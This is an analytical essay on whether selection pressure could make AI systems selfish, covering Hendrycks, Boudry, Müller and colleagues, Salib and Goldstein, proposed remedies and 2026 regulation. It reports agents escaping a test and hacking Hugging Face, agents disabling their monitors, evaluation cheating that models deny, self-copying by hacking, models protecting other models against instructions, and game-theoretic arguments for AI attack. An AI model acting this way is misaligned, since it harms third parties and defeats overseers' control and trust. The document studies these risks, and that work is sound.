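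Hendrycks's later textbook added Nowak's formulas, which give conditions for cooperation to evolve but don't model customers' choices. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026) presents a formal model that separates three processes. In Darwinian evolution, selection acts on existing variants of a model or agent. In Lamarckian evolution, later models inherit improvements that earlier ones learned. In agent-directed evolution, the AIs help direct their own breeding by controlling where the effort to find improvements goes.

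### Evolvable AI

Three scientists took up the same questions in *Evolvable AI*, published in *PNAS* in April 2026. Viktor Müller studies the evolution of viruses, Luc Steels founded an AI laboratory in Brussels, and Eörs Szathmáry co-wrote *The Major Transitions in Evolution*. They discuss AI systems whose components, learning rules and deployment conditions can themselves evolve. In their breeder scenario, humans set the selection criteria and control reproduction. In their ecosystem scenario, selection arises in an open environment without human control. The distinction is very close to Boudry and Friederich's between domesticated and feral AIs, but Müller and his co-authors think we are nearer to the feral kind.

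Some of their evidence comes from digital evolution. In the 1990s the ecologist Tom Ray's program Tierra let small pieces of code copy themselves with occasional errors and compete for memory and processing time. According to *Fundamental constraints to the logic of living systems*, shorter programs that copied themselves faster spread first. Parasites that needed other programs to reproduce came next, followed by parasites of the parasites and defences against them. Cooperation also appeared, but it was between programs, so it doesn't suggest that AIs would cooperate with humans. Tierra supports a claim all parties accept, that unguided selection can produce exploitation in software as it does in animals.

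Müller and his co-authors also discuss the Darwin Gödel Machine, a system that picks a coding agent from an archive, has a language model write a new version and tests the result. They think such techniques are moving closer to an ecosystem. Boudry rightly replies in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* that this is still breeding. He points out that humans chose the tests, which involve fixing bugs and solving coding problems, and that none of the agents reproduces in the wild.

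A better objection is that developers select AIs for intelligence, the trait that lets humans control cows, whereas farmers selected cows for milk, which didn't make them any harder to control. Boudry answers that chess programs have far surpassed the best players without becoming harder to control, but those programs can only play chess. According to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a group of OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment in July 2026 and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test. They weren't trying to make copies of themselves, so this isn't evolved selfishness, but it does suggest that general skill at completing tasks can make AIs harder to control.

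The *PNAS* paper also objects that Boudry and Friederich assume centralised control. Once a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), anyone can copy and modify it, and later users may select for addictiveness or skill at hacking even if the developer selected for docility. Boudry compares these users to the thousands of medieval farmers who bred crops without a central plan. He argues that the users' varied aims make AIs less likely to all evolve in one direction, and that an addictive AI would be like a cigarette, which is harmful because people designed it for profit. This mostly answers the charge that such AIs evolve blindly, but it doesn't make them less harmful, and a single lineage that learned to spread without its owners could cause trouble even if all the others stayed docile.

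In July 2026, *PNAS* published a condensed version of Boudry's critique alongside *Reply to Boudry* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry 2026). Müller and his colleagues appeal to the precautionary principle, which holds that uncertainty does not justify delaying precautions when the possible harm is irreversible. They also argue that breeders of complex AIs can judge only behaviour, which makes rare catastrophic failures hard to find, and that deception gives AIs leverage over people.

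Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, objects that precaution can itself do harm. Several countries suspended the AstraZeneca vaccine over blood clots, although Covid caused far more clots than the vaccine did. He also says that dog breeders, too, could judge only behaviour. However, no dog meets millions of people, and relying on behavioural tests is much riskier when every copy of a model shares the same fault. Suppose a model fails disastrously once in a million uses. Ten thousand test runs would have about a 1% chance of revealing the problem, but if people then used the model 100 million times a day, it would fail about 100 times a day.

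Boudry argues that language models only appear to deceive. In his view, they imitate deceptive humans, and a deployed model's future spread doesn't depend on whether it fools anyone. This is difficult to reconcile with his earlier argument that deception lowers a model's fitness because companies retrain models that they catch deceiving. If getting caught reduces a model's influence on its successors, selection can favor deceptive models that avoid getting caught over those that don't.

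Müller and colleagues add that AI systems have already copied themselves without explicit instructions, and have done so by hacking other computers. They accept that evolution did not produce this behavior. The copying shows that AIs have one of the abilities they would need to go feral, but a feral population would also have to survive our attempts to delete it and vary as it spread.

Boudry expects AIs to go feral at some point, and agrees that partial attempts to remove them would select for those hardest to remove, as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria. But he expects an arms race like the one with computer viruses, and notes that parasites rarely wipe out their hosts. He admits that humans are an exception, having driven several species of large animal to extinction. That exception seems the most relevant case, since humans were more intelligent than the animals they wiped out.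 He answers that feral AIs would face well-behaved AIs working for us, but this will be true only if domestication has worked.

### Who selects AIs now, and for what?

Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, point out that regulators can make little use of the distinction between breeders and ecosystems until someone can measure it. One relevant quantity is the share of AI development that humans still direct.

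Anthropic's figures on its Claude models suggest that humans still do most of the planning, although Claude is getting better at it. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examined about 400,000 coding sessions and found that people typically made most of the decisions about what to do, while Claude made most of the decisions about how to do it. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an internal experiment on choosing the next step at difficult points in research. Claude matched the human researcher's judgement 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026.

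For now, the evidence on who selects favours Boudry and Friederich. They add that selection wouldn't become blind even if AIs took over, since intelligent AIs would plan their own evolution. But spaniels are gentle because their breeders wanted gentle dogs, and an AI choosing its successors with foresight might want something else. Anthropic warns, in a passage quoted in The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*, that rare cases of misalignment could compound if AIs come to build their successors.

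There is also evidence on what developers select for. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company launched in December 2026, includes a test of how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, gives an example of an agent that had to free up space in shared storage and deleted a large file that another team was using. Across 25 scenarios, with five repeats of each variant, the rates included these:

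| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The seven models with the lowest cheating rates all came from OpenAI and Anthropic, which compete as hard as any other developer. This counts against the idea that competition forces developers to build models that cheat. It also fits Boudry's view that companies select against bad behaviour after incidents like the one at Hugging Face. But two companies released models that cheated in more than half of the runs, so cheating doesn't keep a model off the market. Testing whether selection favours cheating would require comparing these rates with how fast each model spreads and how much it influences later ones.

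Low rates of cheating could also mean that some models hide it better or recognise tests. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, reports cheating in all of the institute's capability evaluations. Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that all five models the institute tested on cybersecurity tasks cheated, and that most would not admit it when asked. Asking a model whether it cheated is therefore a poor test, but better tests exist, since the institute caught these models anyway.

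Selection also happens within the training of a single model, where reinforcement learning strengthens whatever behaviour earns reward. A model trained on many tasks might come to seek reward for its own sake, since that would help it earn reward in all of them. Humans design the tasks and the rewards, so this would be domestication in Boudry and Friederich's sense, and it wouldn't support Hendrycks's claim that competition between AIs makes them selfish. But it would weaken the inference from human control to docile AIs, because developers could select for a trait that none of them wanted. The trait may also appear outside tests. According to InternetUA, Anthropic found in August 2026 that models that learned to cheat during training went on to misbehave in more serious ways.

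## What remedies are proposed, and would they work?

Hendrycks thinks selfish AIs are avoidable, but only if people build mechanisms that make AIs cooperate with us. His remedies aim to make selfish AIs less fit than cooperative ones. He thinks none of them is reliable enough alone, and compares them to stacked slices of Swiss cheese, where each slice covers holes in the others.

Combining tests can help a lot. Suppose again that developers have to catch more than 10% of cheating to stop it from spreading. One test that catches 6% isn't enough, but adding a second, independent test that also catches 6% brings the total to 1 − 0.94² = 11.6%. If both tests miss the same cases, though, the second adds nothing, and selection will favour the kinds of cheating that get past both.

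### Incentives

Developers can start with the training objective, the measure of success that determines which behaviour training strengthens. If it rewards honesty, honest AIs should do better. But training rewards whatever scores well, which may not be what developers intended. Hendrycks tells the story of a dog in Paris in 1908 that got a steak for saving a child from the Seine, then began pushing children in so it could rescue them. In a boat-racing game, an AI trained to maximise its score kept circling to hit the same three targets and never finished the course.

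An objective can also work as intended and still do harm, because it leaves out other things people care about. An AI that is an ideal companion may weaken its user's friendships. Hendrycks therefore suggests a moral parliament, in which an AI simulates a debate between delegates of different moral theories and acts on the result. Each theory gets seats in proportion to how likely people think it is to be right. In his example, utilitarians have 40% of the seats, Kantians 30% and virtue ethicists, who focus on good character, 30%. The utilitarians might want to replace humans with happier AIs, while the Kantians would refuse to kill anyone but care less about how well people live. The two groups could agree that humans survive and that the AI makes them as happy as possible.

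This deal depends on the voting rule. Under majority voting, the utilitarians could ignore the Kantians if they won over the virtue ethicists, since those two groups together have 70% of the seats. The virtue ethicists would presumably object to killing everyone too, but then humans would survive because of the virtue ethicists' votes, not because of the bargain. A lottery that gave each theory a chance of winning equal to its share of seats would give all of them more reason to compromise.

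Even AIs with a good parliament would have to compete with AIs that simply pursue profit. Hendrycks warns that AIs able to edit their own values may drop every value except spreading themselves, because those that keep other values fall behind. He also doubts that rewards and punishments can eliminate deception. Humans have punished aggression for thousands of generations, yet the anthropologist Christopher Boehm observed that predatory people mostly restrain themselves when they might get caught, and still pass on their tendencies.

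### Consciences and inspection

Hendrycks proposes giving AI agents an artificial conscience, a separate module that examines the actions an agent is considering and removes the immoral ones. A conscience can restrain an agent even when nobody is watching. He and his colleagues built an early version in *What Would Jiminy Cricket Do?* (2021) for agents playing text adventure games, and it made them behave better without lowering their scores. By 2026 developers were using separate monitors on far more capable agents, but ABC News's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) describes two cases in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken those safeguards. An artificial conscience would likewise work only if the agent couldn't disable it.

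A conscience could also put an AI at an evolutionary disadvantage, because it takes away options, and Hendrycks argues elsewhere that an agent with more options will outcompete one with fewer. Boehm thinks the human conscience evolved because it kept people from doing things that others would punish. An AI's conscience will probably last only if customers or regulators also penalise AIs that lack one.

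Another proposal is to make AIs say only what they believe, so that we could ask them about their plans. Hendrycks worries that this would select for self-deception. The biologist Robert Trivers argues that people deceive themselves in order to deceive others better, and in one survey 94% of academics put themselves in the top half of their field. Removing every AI that knowingly lied would leave those that believed their dangerous plans were safe. This worry seems reasonable, but developers could compare an AI's predictions with what happened and distrust one whose mistakes always favoured itself. This would detect self-deception about small, frequent harms but not about a single catastrophe.

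Hendrycks also wants researchers to examine how neural networks work internally, perhaps using other networks for much of the analysis, though he concedes that the networks being examined may be too complex to understand. Inspection could reveal a plan that an AI hides during tests. However, if developers retrain a model until inspection finds nothing, the model may learn to evade inspection.

### The AI Leviathan

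Hendrycks doesn't expect good individual AIs to be enough, since agents can produce outcomes that none of them wants, so he proposes an institution based on what Boehm calls a reverse dominance hierarchy. Among capuchin monkeys, the strongest male eats first and mates with whichever females he chooses. Humans can band together against a man who tries to dominate them this way, and weapons make it easier for weak people to defeat strong ones. Hendrycks imagines a similar coalition of AIs and humans, called the AI Leviathan after Thomas Hobbes's term for a state to which people give up power in return for protection. An AI that tried to dominate would have to fight all the others, so seeking power would lower its fitness.

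Hendrycks admits that this remedy fails if one AI is stronger than all the others combined. Suppose the second-strongest AI is half as strong as the leader, the third is a third as strong, and so on. Then the next three can restrain the leader, because together they have 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 ≈ 1.08 times its strength. But if strength falls with the square of rank, the second is a quarter as strong and the third a ninth, and all the others together have less than 0.65 of the leader's strength, no matter how many there are.

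The AIs could also collude against humans. Hendrycks thinks this is less likely if their goals differ. But models have already disobeyed instructions to protect other models. This is a bad sign because members of a Leviathan would have to be willing to shut other AIs down. Human coalitions have a reason to protect members who add to their strength. If humans added almost nothing, the AIs could keep the coalition and leave them out.

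### Making AIs depend on humans

Hendrycks therefore wants AIs in the Leviathan to need us. Reef-building corals give algae shelter and the compounds they need for photosynthesis, and the algae pass on as much as 90% of the organic material they produce. Humans would be in the coral's position, looking after a more productive partner. Engineers could design AIs that can't spread without human help or can't function properly unless humans are doing well. But an AI that escaped this requirement could work more efficiently, so Hendrycks expects selection to produce AIs that escape it, and he sees the requirement as a way to gain time.

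The biologists Paul Rainey and Michael Hochberg think interdependence could develop further without anyone planning it. Bownds's *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?* (2025) reproduces the opening of their paper, in which they argue that humans and AI could become a single unit on which selection acts, much as two microbes merged to form the first complex cell. *Between Cooperation and Convergence* (2025), from the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology, describes a possible future in which humans supply reproduction and energy while AI handles information. In it, Hochberg says such a change wouldn't necessarily be threatening, since many of life's major transitions involved a loss of autonomy.

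If humans and AIs could reproduce only together, an AI would gain nothing by destroying its human partner. But relying on AI every day doesn't make their reproduction depend on each other. Rainey (2023), in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, says that children would have to inherit the interactions that affect fitness, for example by receiving AI devices with algorithms copied from their parents' devices. Today a company can give the same model to millions of people, and the model's spread doesn't depend on how many children they have. An inheritance rule would work only if AIs couldn't spread in other ways, which would require strict control over copying.

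Rainey's *Autogenic transitions in individuality* (2026) describes how companies might change in a similar way. A firm could store its routines and decision-making in an AI system, copy the system to a new site and recruit people to work with it. Competition would then favour the combinations of people and AI that produced the most successful copies, and firms might keep the employees who best followed the AI's decisions. Rainey warns that partners that reproduce together don't necessarily share control. The microbe that became the mitochondrion, which supplies the cell's energy, lost most of its genes and came under the control of the nucleus. Humans could become essential but subordinate in the same way, so a merger might ensure our survival without giving us much say in how we live.

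### Should AIs have rights?

Hendrycks ends his paper by recommending that we fund safety research, avoid giving AIs rights for the next several decades, and cooperate internationally to end the competitive pressure that drives selection. He also advises against building AIs that can suffer or that deserve rights for other reasons. He objects to early rights because they would limit our influence over which AIs are fittest. If an AI had a right not to be switched off, for example, we might be unable to remove it for being selfish.

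Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, argue that giving AIs some rights would make humans safer. Both have ties to Hendrycks's Center for AI Safety. They first model humanity and an AI with different goals as players in a prisoner's dilemma. If both attack, each gets a payoff of 1,000. If neither attacks, each gets 3,000. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. Each side therefore does better by attacking, whatever the other does. Punishment can't deter an AI that already expects humans to shut it down, because it has nothing to lose.

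Salib and Goldstein would give AIs the right to make contracts, own property and sue for harm. Humans and AIs could then trade, each gaining 3 from every exchange. After 1,667 exchanges, each would have more than the 5,000 it could get from a successful attack.

This calculation does not discount future gains. With enough discounting, no number of exchanges would make peace better than attacking, although Salib and Goldstein say that discounting would generally just mean that more exchanges are needed. If trade has a probability p of ending for good after each exchange, the expected total is 3/p, which exceeds 5,000 only if p is below 0.06%. If p is 0.1%, the total is 3,000 and attacking yields more, however patient the AI is. With one exchange a day, a p of 0.06% means about a 20% chance each year that trade will end. Peace therefore requires both sides to expect the arrangement to last.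 Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that even then, an AI that expects humans to attack should attack first. They favour granting rights early partly because making this sacrifice would show that humans want peace.

Salib and Goldstein also need to answer Hendrycks's claim that we will have little to offer AIs. They appeal to comparative advantage, which depends on what each side gives up to do a task. A lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour might need half an hour to do her own taxes, which costs her $500 in lost earnings. She would be better off hiring an accountant for $300, even if the accountant is slower. Likewise, an AI that is short of computer chips might pay people to maintain its servers so that it can use its chips for something more valuable. But this may fail if the AI is short of energy, because humans need energy too. Salib and Goldstein concede that such an AI would have a strong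 incentive to seize the power supply.

This is a good reply to the idea that AIs can't gain from trading with us once they are better at everything. But, as with reciprocity, an AI that gains from trade can still gain more by taking what people have, unless it would lose a lot by fighting. Salib and Goldstein suggest keeping those losses high, for example with a system that could cripple the production of advanced chips in an emergency. They accept that an AI powerful enough to win with almost no losses would have no reason to cooperate. Rights might therefore help only while AIs are dangerous but can still be beaten, and if Hendrycks's wait lasts decades, that period could end before AIs get any rights.

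Both proposals would restrict copying. Salib and Goldstein would deny AIs a right to reproduce, because AIs could quickly outnumber us, as well as rights to improve themselves or to comprehensive privacy. Property rights for AIs could help the Leviathan, since an AI that profits from trading with humans has a reason to stop other AIs from destroying us.

The disagreement about switching AIs off may also be smaller than it looks. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) argues that existing law balances rights against each other and would allow an off-switch for AIs with rights, as long as they received due process. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) points out that people can take an AI offline temporarily without permanent harm. A pause may be all that Hendrycks needs, since an AI that is offline can't spread. But the pause would have to come before any court hearing, or the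 AI could copy itself while it waited.

### Controls on copying

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry propose restricting AI replication, treating variants of a model as genetic material, and changing selection pressures so that deceptive or uncontrollable AIs do worse, according to the abstract in The Living Library. HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge* reports that they want human control over AI reproduction to be centralised and absolute, because imperfect control selects for AIs that can escape it.

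Imperfect control can still work. Suppose an escaped AI would make three copies of itself before someone deleted it. If defenders block 70% of the copies, each AI leaves 0.9 successors on average and the population dies out. If they block only 60%, each leaves 1.2 and the population grows. A new variant that avoided half the blocks at the 70% rate would leave 1.95, so Müller and his co-authors are right to worry about resistance. But such variants are less likely to appear in a small population, which is a good reason to start blocking copies early.

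Controlling variation may be easier than preventing all copying. In *Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026), a language model wrote a "genome" that built and trained offspring, which passed it on with mutations for several generations. Some populations instead set their mutation rate to zero, copied themselves perfectly, and stopped evolving, because Lewontin's conditions require variation. Regulators could let AIs make exact copies but require human approval for any change. Selection could still act on existing differences, and identical models can behave differently if they have different instructions or memories. Regulators would therefore have to assess more than the model. Rana and Singh propose an "evolvability risk assessment" that also covers the agent system around it.

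### What governments have done

Hendrycks wants regulators to treat AI somewhat like aviation, where an aircraft needs approval before it enters service. The European Union has moved part of the way. The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (2026) reports that since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine their providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Keeping a model off a large market directly lowers its fitness, and the threat of this gives companies a reason to select for safety. But the agents that hacked Hugging Face escaped from a test inside a company, and some lawyers argue that an exemption for research covers such tests, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports*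 (2026).

Salib and Goldstein note that a 2023 US executive order called for monitoring the risk that AIs would replicate themselves. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

Ending competition between countries is harder. Hendrycks imagines leaders in a war who think that giving AI more control over weapons carries a 10% risk of losing control of the AI, but that holding back means certain defeat. They might reasonably take the risk unless they could trust the enemy to hold back too. Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reports that the two countries set up regular talks and a channel for AI incidents in September 2026. Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) reports that after meeting Xi Jinping in November, Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details. An incident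 channel could help each side trust the other, but it doesn't stop either from building more powerful AIs. Also in November, the United States began requiring licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).
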